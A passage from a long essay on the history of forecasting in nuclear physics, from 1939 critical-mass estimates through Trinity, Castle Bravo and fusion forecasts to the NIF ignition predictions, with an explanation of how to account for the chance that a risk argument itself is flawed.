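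A guess can be both wrong and reasonable, so the two papers conflict only if Frisch and Peierls should have known better, and there is a good case that they should have. Merle Tuve, a physicist in Washington, had measured fission in ordinary uranium using neutrons with too little energy to split uranium-238, so any fissions came from uranium-235. He found a fission cross-section of 0.003 barns per uranium atom. Since only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, its cross-section had to be about 0.4 barns. Bohr and John Wheeler reported the result in their 1939 paper on fission. Frisch and Peierls knew that paper, and Mark Chadwick finds it strange that they seem to have missed the measurement.

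But Tuve's figure was about a third of the true value, and using it would have made their answer worse. In their formula, 0.4 barns gives a critical mass of about nine tons, which is 200 times too high. Including scattering would have lowered the estimate, but not enough. American physicists who included it calculated in 1941 that a bare sphere would need 720 kg if the cross-section were 0.5 barns. A government given an estimate of nine tons in March 1940 would probably have taken no more interest in it than in Perrin's 44 tons.

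Luck played a part, because the error made a bomb look easier to build. But the claim that a bomb was possible did not depend on the error, since an aircraft can carry 46 kg as well as 600 grams. Frisch and Peierls had also seen that fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 would multiply quickly enough for a powerful explosion, and this was correct whatever the cross-section turned out to be.

The error mattered much more for cost. The memorandum describes a plant producing 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, which would need six days to make 600 grams but about 15 months to make 46 kg. In a less technical companion paper, Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost, but still called it "certainly not prohibitive".

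They should also have given a range. The evidence available in 1940 allowed cross-sections from about 0.4 to 10 barns, for which their formula gives critical masses from nine tons down to 600 grams. That range would have been too wide for a minister to plan a factory, but it could have shown him that the cross-section was the first thing to measure.

### The British and American reports of 1941

In mid-1940 the British government set up a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the subject, attributes the decision to the memorandum. One member was James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. He knew Tuve's result and saw that the memorandum's 10 barns was far too high. He also suspected that Tuve's 0.4 barns was too low, because it was much smaller than the nucleus, which presents a target of about 1.7 barns. He remembered that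 Bohr expected fission cross-sections not to exceed the size of the nucleus. These two rough clues gave him a range of 0.4 to 1.7 barns, which contains the true value of 1.2 and was much better than the memorandum's guess. He started a programme with Frisch at Liverpool to measure the cross-section.

By the summer of 1941 the committee had settled on 2 barns as the likely fission cross-section and 1.5 barns as a pessimistic value. These gave critical masses of 9 kg and 43 kg. The 43 kg figure was almost right, but only because errors cancelled again. The 1.5-barn cross-section was still slightly too high, while the figure for scattering and other collisions was too low.

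A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (1941), led by Arthur Compton, reported to the Academy's president in November. It put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kg and attributed the wide range chiefly to uncertainty about the cross-section. According to an appendix, measurements on ordinary uranium gave about 3 barns for uranium-235 if the fissions came mainly from that isotope, but perhaps only 0.5 if uranium-238 contributed. The committee thought the higher value more likely but could not rule out the lower one. This sixfold difference in cross-section changes the critical mass by a factor of more than 20.

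| Estimate | Material | Fission cross-section assumed | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrin, May 1939 | ordinary uranium, bare | – | 44 tons |
| Perrin, May 1939 | ordinary uranium with reflector | – | 13 tons |
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | uranium-235, bare | 10 barns | 0.6 kg |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941, likely | uranium-235, bare | 2 barns | 9 kg (about 10 kg for a bomb) |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941, pessimistic | uranium-235, bare | 1.5 barns | 43 kg |
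| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | uranium-235 with reflector | 0.5 to 3 barns | 2–100 kg |
| Modern value | uranium-235, bare | 1.2 barns | 46 kg |

The Academy's range is for uranium inside a reflector, which typically cuts the critical mass to a little less than half, so it should be compared with about 20 kg, not 46. The range includes both values, but its top is 50 times its bottom, so it was very likely to include the correct value. The Academy's committee argued that the exact size did not matter much, since a larger bomb would also be more destructive. That was a fair point about the weapon, but size still mattered for the factory, which would have to separate every kilogram.

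The estimates did not improve steadily, either. In February 1942, after both reports, Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer studied the problem again and estimated 5 kg, which was further from the true value than the British committee's likely value.

Physicists became confident that a bomb would work before they could say precisely how much uranium it would need. In October 1941 James Chadwick told two American visitors that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99 per cent chance of producing an explosion. The Academy's committee called success "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". Less than three years earlier, Fermi had put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent. By 1941 physicists had counted the neutrons released by fission and shown that the cross-section, though uncertain, could not be tiny. Their estimates of the mass needed still differed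 by a factor of 50, but a bomb was feasible anywhere in that range.

### Scoring the MAUD report

The MAUD Committee (1941) began its report by saying that its members had started with "more skepticism than belief". They knew that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, and that even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money. But they thought their estimate of the critical size was very unlikely to be wrong by enough to overturn their conclusions. They gave figures for size, date and cost, so others could later check them.

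The committee's forecast of the explosive yield was impressively close for a weapon nobody had built. Ord reports that the committee expected about 10 kg of uranium-235 to release as much energy as 3,600 tons of TNT. (The report's own summary gives a destructive effect of 1,800 tons, presumably because the committee expected only half of the energy to do damage.) The Hiroshima bomb released about 13,000 tons, nearly four times the forecast, but it contained five or six times as much uranium as the committee had planned for. The committee therefore overestimated the yield per kilogram by a factor of roughly one and a half.

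The committee did far worse on cost. It estimated that a plant producing about a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost £5 million, or $20 million. The American plants cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. The comparison is fair because by the end of the war they were also producing roughly a kilogram a day, enough for one bomb every two months. But the committee expected that output to supply three bombs a month (Ord says ten a year), so it underestimated the plant cost for a given output of bombs by a factor of more than 200.

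The committee underestimated operating costs too. It expected to spend $1.4 million on each bomb, and Ord puts the American figure at $97 million, about 70 times as much. He points out that the error is smaller per kilogram, a factor of about 13, because each bomb used more uranium than planned. The committee's mistake about the critical mass therefore explains part of the error in cost, but most of it came from the engineering. The committee had done nearly all it could in the laboratory, and it was estimating the cost of a factory unlike any that existed.

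The Academy's committee had warned that its cost figures were only the roughest estimates. It expected a separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million, which was closer than the British figure but still only a seventeenth to a ninth of what the Americans spent.

Both groups' forecasts of timing were surprisingly close. The British committee thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, about two and a half years away, if work started immediately and met no major unforeseen difficulty. The United States did not commit itself fully until September 1942, and from then it took just under three years. The Academy's committee allowed three or four years with all possible effort, and the bombs came after three years and nine months. These forecasts were accurate partly because the American government was willing to pay many times what either group had expected.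 Had it stuck to either budget, both dates would surely have been wrong.

### How American and German experts missed it

Of the five countries with wartime nuclear programmes, only Britain and the Soviet Union are known to have worked out for themselves that a uranium-235 bomb needs fast neutrons. The MAUD Committee had worried that its ideas "would be likely to suggest themselves to any capable physicist", including a German one, which seemed reasonable because the step from fission to such a bomb looks small.

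By October 1939, American physicists knew about fission, had the neutron counts, and had a government committee, formed after Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. But for two years, according to Ord, the American programme did not consider using fast neutrons in uranium-235. Slow neutrons seemed the natural choice because nuclei absorb them more readily. They are the right choice for a reactor, and the American effort was mostly directed at producing power. This suggests that good physicists can miss an answer for years while working on a related problem.

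Expert panels did not correct the oversight on their own. The National Academy had reported on uranium in May and July 1941. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, found the second report disappointing, according to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a US Department of Energy history. Days later he received a draft of the British report. The official copies went to Lyman Briggs, head of the American uranium committee, who filed them without showing them to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men pressed the case in Washington.

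The Academy's confident third report followed in November and gave the British conclusion only partly independent support. Its appendix used a secret British calculation of how much energy a bomb would release, and two senior American scientists had just visited Britain to learn about the work. The American physicists checked the calculations themselves, and one of them, Oppenheimer, got an answer ten times larger than the others. Even so, counting the two national panels as separate forecasts would have overstated the evidence.

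Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theorist, came close to the same idea before Frisch and Peierls did. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) examines the report he wrote for the German army between December 1939 and February 1940. Heisenberg stated that an explosion was possible only in almost pure uranium-235, and that it could exceed the strongest existing explosives by several powers of ten. But he did not calculate a critical mass, so the army could not judge the cost. Some of his colleagues were still thinking about an explosive reactor that used slow neutrons, a design that Frisch and Peierls had ruled out in a few lines.

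Historians disagree about why Heisenberg did not go further. British intelligence held him and other German scientists at Farm Hall, a house in England, and secretly recorded them. On 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, he explained the critical mass to Hahn with a rough argument. A neutron moves about 6 cm at a time in a random direction, and an explosion takes about 80 generations of fissions. After 80 random steps, a neutron would typically be about 54 cm (√80 × 6) from where it began. A uranium sphere with that radius weighs more than 12 tons. The argument overestimates the critical mass because it requires the neutrons to stay in the uranium throughout.

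The historian Paul Lawrence Rose concluded that Heisenberg misunderstood critical mass throughout the war. Meyer and Schwarz argue that Rose misread a ratio in the wartime report, and that Heisenberg was simplifying for Hahn, a chemist. They think Heisenberg knew the critical mass was a matter of kilograms and could easily have calculated it. Their reading of the ratio seems sound, but Heisenberg's ability to do the calculation doesn't show that he did it. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* concludes that he apparently made no bomb calculation before August 1945.

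He then made one within about a week of the news of Hiroshima. In a lecture to his fellow prisoners on 14 August, he cut his estimate of the critical radius from 54 to 6.2 centimetres, using essentially the same theory as the physicists at Los Alamos and his own rough value for the cross-section.

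## How nuclear predictions fared when tested, 1942 to 1954

Physicists could check their understanding of chain reactions by building small reactors, although they could not check the bomb estimates of 1940 and 1941 by building a miniature bomb. By 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago was stacking graphite bricks and lumps of uranium into what they called a pile. A small pile loses too many neutrons through its surface to keep a reaction going, so before building a large one, the team wanted to know how large it had to be.

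### The critical layer in Chicago

Fermi's team first found what k would be in an infinitely large pile, which would have no surface for neutrons to escape through. They put a neutron source at one end of a pile far too small to sustain a reaction and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with distance. The more slowly they thin out, the higher k is. Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) gives k as 1.067 for a lattice of uranium metal and 1.039 for one of uranium oxide. From these values the team could calculate how large a real pile had to be for the surplus over 1 to just cover the leakage.

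Fermi's team took precautions in case their prediction was wrong. They built the pile inside a tent of balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air, which absorbs some neutrons, if the pile fell short of criticality. As the pile rose, they also left a piece of indium foil near its centre each night and measured in the morning how radioactive the neutrons had made it. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so they needed no other source. Fermi then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's count. This figure falls to zero at the critical size, like the inverse plot that reactor operators use.

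| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Radius² ÷ count | Critical layer, from a straight line through this row and the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The last column, calculated from Fermi's figures, shows the forecast improving as the threshold gets closer. A straight-line forecast made at 25 layers would have put the critical point eight layers too low. One made at 54 layers puts it at 56, where Fermi's own curve also reached zero.

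The team added one more layer, the 57th. On 2 December 1942 they withdrew the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips, and the reaction began to grow, doubling about once a minute. They stopped it with the safety rods at about half a watt. The value of k for the whole pile was about 1.0006. The growth was slow because a small percentage of the neutrons emerge some time after fission, which let the team cross the threshold gently.

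Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, recalled in a Nuclear Museum interview that the team had calculated the critical layer from the previous nights' readings and agreed he would go home when he reached it. He remembered it as the 51st layer, but the report's figures rule that out.

The forecast of 56 layers was a short extrapolation because the pile was nearly finished. Predictions from the small piles were a harder test, and they were also fairly accurate. Fermi concluded that the small piles had understated the multiplication factor, k, by 0.003 or 0.004. The critical size depends on how far k exceeds 1, which was only about 0.054, so the error in that excess was 6 or 7 per cent. On his figures, the small piles implied a critical radius of 367 centimetres, compared with an actual radius of about 355, so the team would have expected to need roughly three more layers than they did.

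The government's plans depended heavily on that forecast. According to *Computations Forecast Success*, an account of the experiment, officials were already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont over a plant that would apply the pile's principles on an industrial scale. It became the $350 million Hanford works, which made plutonium. The gamble was fairly reasonable because the small piles contained the same materials as the large one and ran on the same physics, so the team was extrapolating only in size.

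### The betting pool at Trinity

An implosion bomb can't be built up to a chain reaction one layer at a time. The laboratory at Los Alamos originally planned to rely instead on a gun design, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another down a barrel, but in the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's experiments suggested that this would fail. Carr (2021) explains in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-240, that splits spontaneously and would set off the chain reaction before the pieces had come together. When further results confirmed this in July, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, gave priority to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The United States dropped the uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima without a full-scale test, but few people at Los Alamos trusted the implosion bomb enough to use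 it untested, so they tested one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in what they called the Trinity test.

Six days earlier, the laboratory's most probable figure for the yield was 4,000 tons, according to *Los Alamos*, a history of the wartime project. Its scientists also ran a betting pool. Science Musings (1992), a newspaper column drawing on the historian Richard Rhodes, says that each put in a dollar. Several of the guesses survive, some only by repute:

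| Scientist | Guess (tons of TNT) |
|---|---|
| Norman Ramsey | 0 |
| Robert Oppenheimer | 200 or 300 (accounts differ) |
| George Kistiakowsky, head of the explosives division | about 1,000 |
| Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division | 8,000 |
| Isidor Rabi | 18,000 |
| Edward Teller | 45,000 |

The first measurement of the Trinity test put the yield at about 18,000 tons of TNT, so Rabi won the betting pool. His win is not evidence of forecasting skill, since he arrived late and chose 18,000 only because other people had taken all the low numbers.

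Leaving out Ramsey's zero, the highest guess was at least 150 times the lowest, although these people had worked on the bomb for years and had the same data. They disagreed partly because each had to combine two forecasts into one number: whether the implosion would work, and how large the explosion would be if it did. Two days before the test, Edward Creutz set off a copy of the device with no plutonium in it, and the first results suggested that the real one would fail. Bethe rechecked the data and concluded that it would most likely work. Kistiakowsky was sure of his explosives but says in the Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations of the yield. He offered Oppenheimer six or seven hundred dollars against ten that there would be some nuclear reaction, a bet worth making only if he was more than 98 per cent sure. Yet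 he expected only about 1,000 tons, which the Nuclear Secrecy Blog gives as the laboratory's minimum for a usable weapon.

(Oppenheimer's side of that bet tells us little about his state of mind. At those odds, a 2 per cent chance of failure was enough to make it worth ten dollars.)

A betting pool is also a poor survey, since a player does best by picking a number nobody else has taken. But the official planning figures were also too low. The test plans assumed a yield between 100 and 10,000 tons, and the safety arrangements allowed for 20,000. The explosion exceeded the planned range and, according to later measurements, the safety allowance too. Combining the guesses would not have helped much. The median of the four non-zero guesses other than Rabi's is about 4,500 tons, close to the official figure and roughly a fifth of the true yield. *Los Alamos* reports that most bets were on small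 numbers, so the median of the full pool was probably even lower.

About forty seconds after the flash of the Trinity test, Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed, saw how far they moved, and estimated the yield at 10,000 tons of TNT. His estimate, based on one crude measurement, was closer than any of the surviving guesses made before the test except Rabi's.

Trinity's yield has been hard to measure. Chemists estimated the fraction of the plutonium that split by comparing the fission products in the debris with the plutonium left over, but they struggled to find samples with a representative mixture of the two. Each kilogram that splits completely releases as much energy as 18,200 tons of TNT, and the bomb held about six kilograms. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) traces the present official figure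 of 21,000 tons to a 1963 reassessment that drew on tests at Bikini in 1946. The team analysed thirteen pieces of the glass that the explosion made from desert sand. The short-lived fission products had decayed, so they measured the tiny excess of stable atoms left behind and estimated the yield at 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000.

Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, obtained a much lower figure of 9,100 tons, give or take 4,500, from four pieces of the glass. But they attribute this to the plutonium alone, and about a third of the official total came from the uranium shell around it. They also say that one of their simplifying assumptions makes the figure too low. Their result is therefore not a good reason to lower the total. Rabi would still win at 21,000 or 24,800 tons, and the remaining uncertainty about the yield is small compared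 with the spread of the guesses.

### More than one route to a bomb

Much could go wrong with each bomb, but a programme had several routes to one, so a forecaster in 1942 who multiplied the odds of every step would have underestimated its chance of success. Ord's diagram of the prerequisites stacks the steps that every programme needed and puts alternatives side by side. Every programme needed the ideas of fission and the chain reaction, and then a major political commitment. After that it could build either a uranium-235 bomb or a plutonium bomb. It could separate the uranium with centrifuges, electromagnets or gas diffusion, and make the plutonium in a reactor that used graphite or heavy water.

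Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that each of the three ways of separating uranium has a 50 per cent chance of working and the gun design has a 90 per cent chance. For plutonium, suppose the reactor and the chemical plant each have an 80 per cent chance and implosion has 50. If the outcomes are independent, then:

uranium bomb, one separation method: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

uranium bomb, any of three methods: (1 − 0.5³) × 0.9 = 0.79

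plutonium bomb: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32

at least one bomb: 1 − (0.21 × 0.68) = 0.86

Someone who tracked only one route would put the chance of success at 45 or 32 per cent, but under the same assumptions it is 86 per cent.

The gain from having several routes is smaller if they can fail together. All of them needed government money, so if the chance of getting it is 70 per cent, the 86 per cent chance of success falls to 60 per cent. They also depended on much of the same physics. In the extreme case, any problem that stops one separation method stops all three, and having three gives no better chance of success than having one.

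The people running a programme also have to know about the alternatives and be able to pay for them. The Americans pursued nearly all of them at once, which protected them against surprises. Gaseous diffusion took 26 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, electromagnetic separation 24 and the Hanford plutonium works 20. When the gun design failed for plutonium, the laboratory had already thought of implosion. Ord suspects that if the Americans had foreseen the trouble with plutonium earlier, they might have given up on it. They ended up dropping a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb three days apart.

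Ord drew the diagram with hindsight, so nearly every branch on it could have led to a bomb. A forecaster in 1942 would have had to include routes that turned out to be dead ends, and would have missed some that worked. The diagram is a good reason not to estimate the odds of a bomb by multiplying the probabilities of the steps on a single path, but the odds can't be calculated from the diagram either.

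### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Trinity settled whether an implosion bomb would work, but a question Teller raised in the summer of 1942 was too dangerous to settle with a test. Oppenheimer had gathered a small group at Berkeley, including Teller, Bethe, Emil Konopinski and Serber, and they discussed using a fission bomb to ignite a much larger fusion explosion, in which light nuclei join together. Teller noticed that either kind of bomb would produce heat without precedent on Earth, which might make nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea fuse in a reaction that would spread around the world.

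Oppenheimer took the possibility of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Such a fire can spread only if fusion heats the surrounding air faster than the air loses energy, mostly as radiation. Ord reports that ignition had seemed possible only because Teller had used very cautious assumptions, and that further work convinced Teller and the others that it was impossible. Carr credits Bethe and, later, Konopinski with showing this. On the eve of Trinity, Fermi was still jokingly taking bets on whether the test would destroy the world.

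The safety margin in such a calculation is the factor by which the loss exceeds the gain. If the loss were ten times the gain, the fusion rate could be several times higher than expected and the air would still cool. This margin protects against a wrong value for something already in the equations, but not necessarily against a reaction that the physicists left out.

They were also poorly placed to catch an omission. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and because they wanted the bomb, they also wanted it to be safe to test. Ord thinks they should at least have asked one team to argue that ignition was possible and another to repeat the analysis from scratch. The Germans apparently did less. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could run out of control, and said he never got a final answer.

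### Castle Bravo

American physicists left out a reaction when they designed the hydrogen bomb for Castle Bravo, a test in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The bomb's main fuel was lithium, which is naturally a mixture of two isotopes. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers at Los Alamos assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing, and they removed much of it. But fast neutrons break up lithium-7 too, which also produces tritium. Ord says the remaining lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

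Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, the bomb's designers predicted a yield of about 5 million tons of TNT, within a range of 4 to 8 million. The actual yield was 15 million tons, three times their central estimate and nearly twice the top of their range. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Ord thinks the Bravo accident casts doubt on the wartime calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, because the Bravo team had more time and knew more about fusion but still made a serious mistake. The comparison is fair but imperfect. The Bravo designers needed a best estimate of the yield, whereas a physicist trying only to rule out ignition can assume the fastest reactions that physics allows and check whether ignition is still impossible. That makes the conclusion more reliable, though an overlooked process could invalidate either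 calculation.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving its chance if the argument is sound. To get the overall chance, one must also consider that it may not be. Where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

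In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw, and if it is flawed we still think the disaster very unlikely, again one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

which is one in a million, or a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

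The formula also applies to a claim that something is impossible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ignition calculation had a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and that if it was flawed, the air had a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning. The risk is then 1 in 100,000. With more than two billion people alive, the expected death toll from a single test is over 20,000.

An allowance of one in a thousand for a flaw is probably generous to the experts. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every paper got the scrutiny that those in leading journals do. Hospital staff get 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, needed about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000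 chance of error at each step would add up to 0.3 per cent, yet the study put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year. Similarly, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, spoke of odds of disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake.

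Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a faulty theory, since nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Rechecking the arithmetic would have exposed only the NASA error.

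The best reply to their argument is that the answer depends almost entirely on a number nobody knows, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in their example drops from one in a million to two in a billion, hardly different from the original report's figure. An argument can also contain a mistake and still reach the right conclusion, as the Brookhaven case shows. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. When they corrected for this, the estimated risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier limit.

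Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what this number should be, but argue that anyone who wants to use a tiny value has to defend it. That seems right when the stakes are this high. The formula gives a good reason not to take "one in a billion" at face value, but not a better figure. A second, independent argument is more useful because it helps in the same way as a second route to the bomb. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any which did not would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for there to be any danger.

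Some critics say that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses AI risks, argues that a similar objection is irrelevant when the claimed chance of disaster is far from tiny.

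The formula changes moderate probabilities little, but it lowers very high ones and raises very low ones. In 1941 James Chadwick put the chance that pure uranium-235 would explode at 99 per cent. If his argument had a 5 per cent chance of being unsound, and an explosion had no better than an even chance in that case, he should have said about 97 per cent.

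## Jumps that were promised and failed, and jumps nobody predicted, 1955 to 2025

Seventeen months after Castle Bravo, 1,200 scientists met in Geneva for a conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, predicted that people would soon control fusion, the hydrogen bomb's reaction, as they already controlled fission. Gateway House, an Indian research institute, quotes him as predicting that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. TIME's *The Atomic Future* (1955) took him to mean useful electricity by 1975. Some scientists thought this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted that he was being conservative. No power station runs on fusion yet.

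Bhabha had some good evidence. The hydrogen bomb had shown how much energy fusion releases, and a pound of heavy hydrogen cost $140, against $11,000 for a pound of uranium-235. He also pointed out that no known law of physics ruled out controlled fusion. But none of this indicated when fusion power would arrive. He based his date on an analogy with fission, noting that Fermi's pile was less than 15 years old. The analogy was weak because Fermi's team had measured the multiplication factor in small piles before building the large one, and fusion researchers had no such measurement. Bhabha's suggestions for heating the fuel, such as particle accelerators and shaped charges of TNT, were untested. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, correctly called fusion power a long-range project unless somebody made an unforeseen breakthrough.

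The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, later judged Bhabha's forecast true "in some sense". Within 20 years, ring-shaped magnetic machines called tokamaks had confined gas at over ten million degrees and produced neutrons. This reading is generous, because the machines consumed far more energy than they released. Advocates also kept setting dates. In 1980 the American magnetic fusion programme had a deadline of 2000 for a working power plant, as Stephen Dean of Fusion Power Associates recalls in Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016).

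### ZETA's neutrons

In August 1957 physicists at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, started up ZETA, a ring-shaped machine that squeezed hot gas with an electric current. It soon produced neutrons, which deuterium (heavy hydrogen) gives off when it fuses. The team believed the gas had reached 1 to 5 million degrees, hot enough for fusion, and announced the result in January 1958. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas.

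Other physicists at Harwell then measured the neutrons' energies. In a uniformly hot gas the nuclei move in every direction, so the neutrons should have the same average energy in every direction. ZETA's neutrons were more energetic in one direction, because instabilities in the gas had created electric fields that accelerated a few nuclei into the rest. Harwell withdrew the claim in May. The neutrons were real, but the team had been wrong to infer a temperature from them. Earlier machines had produced misleading neutrons in the same way, so Cockcroft had reason to allow more than a 10 per cent chance of error. Later in 1958 an American machine, Scylla I, did produce fusion in a hot gas.

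### The laser that should have worked by 2012

Lasers offered another route to fusion. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium about two millimetres across. When these nuclei fuse, they release neutrons, which mostly escape, and helium nuclei, which can heat the remaining fuel and make it fuse faster. If this heating outpaces the cooling, the reaction accelerates. Before the Trinity test, physicists had asked whether this could happen in the atmosphere, but at NIF they wanted it to happen. They count a shot as ignition if the target gain, the ratio of fusion energy to the laser energy that reaches the target, is greater than 1.

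When the National Ignition Facility (NIF) opened in 2009, its officials said it would achieve ignition by 30 September 2012. According to Science News' *Ignition Failed*, many simulations predicted comfortable success, with an energy output up to 100 times what the laser put in. Each simulation used more than a million lines of code, and the modellers had measurements from hundreds of nuclear tests. But nobody had used a laser with even a hundredth of NIF's energy. Kirk Levedahl, who managed the work for the US Department of Energy, said afterwards that everyone knew they were extrapolating further than they believed they could. Simulations had also predicted ignition for the laboratory's previous laser, Nova, which never came close.

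The laser worked well, but the capsules lost their shape as they collapsed, and cold material from the shell mixed with the fuel. In November 2011 Steve Koonin, the department's under secretary for science, reported that the best shots had produced only 20 per cent of the predicted yield, even after modellers had adjusted the simulations to fit earlier results. Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* (2011) also reports that the facility's index of progress towards ignition stood at 10 per cent of its target. The index was still at 10 per cent when Crandall (2012) summarised the views of outside experts in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*.

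The review traced the failure to particular steps in the model. Modellers had to correct the X-ray energy reaching the capsule by up to 60 per cent to reproduce the shots. They had also expected to drive the capsule inwards at 370 kilometres a second before mixing became a problem, but yields fell sharply above 300. No expert thought ignition likely by the end of 2012. Several were optimistic about reaching it within a few years, but it took ten.

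Forecasts then became too pessimistic. By 2016 the department was asking whether the facility could ignite at all "in its current configuration", and it reported that the codes lacked the physics needed for a confident prediction. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, claimed vindication for his 1995 prediction that instabilities and magnetic fields would prevent the symmetrical implosions that ignition requires. He had been right to distrust the promise, but the same facility ignited a capsule in 2022, after changes to the capsules and a modest increase in laser energy. A model's unreliability is a good reason to doubt its predictions of success, but not to predict permanent failure.

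### A coin flip calculated from four shots

The facility improved slowly for years. Its designers replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, made them larger, and kept them rounder as they collapsed. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from 1.9 MJ of laser light, a target gain of 0.7. The team repeated the design three times and found it extremely sensitive to small flaws. Near the threshold, such flaws can eliminate most of the yield. A slightly lopsided capsule, for example, loses some heat, so the fuel fuses more slowly and heats itself less.

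The repeats were disappointing as experiments but useful for forecasting, because they showed how much nominally identical shots could differ. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory's modellers used the repeats to predict the next design.

They began with a simulation of a collapsing capsule and varied eight inputs, including the timing of the shock waves, the unevenness of the X-rays and the amount of shell material mixed into the fuel. Most of these flaws are hard to observe directly, but the simulation also calculates quantities that instruments can measure, such as the number of neutrons, the temperature and shape of the hot fuel, and the moment of peak fusion.

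The modellers then worked backwards, asking which flaws would explain the measurements from each of the four shots. By Bayes's rule,

P(flaws | measurements) ∝ P(measurements | flaws) × P(flaws)

The last term is what experts thought likely beforehand. The middle term is high when a simulated capsule with those flaws gives results close to the real ones. Mapping the answer requires trying about a million combinations, far too many for the full simulation, so the team ran the simulation about 30,000 times and trained a neural network to imitate it in a tiny fraction of the time.

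This gave a range of plausible flaws for each shot, and the team combined the four into one distribution describing how much the flaws vary from shot to shot. The new design used 2.05 MJ of laser energy and a slightly thicker capsule. With perhaps two weeks before a shot, the team could not afford another 30,000 simulations. They ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and used these to adjust the existing network, a technique called transfer learning. Finally, they drew many sets of flaws from the distribution, applied them to the new design and counted:

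P(ignition) ≈ draws that yield more than 2.05 MJ ÷ all draws

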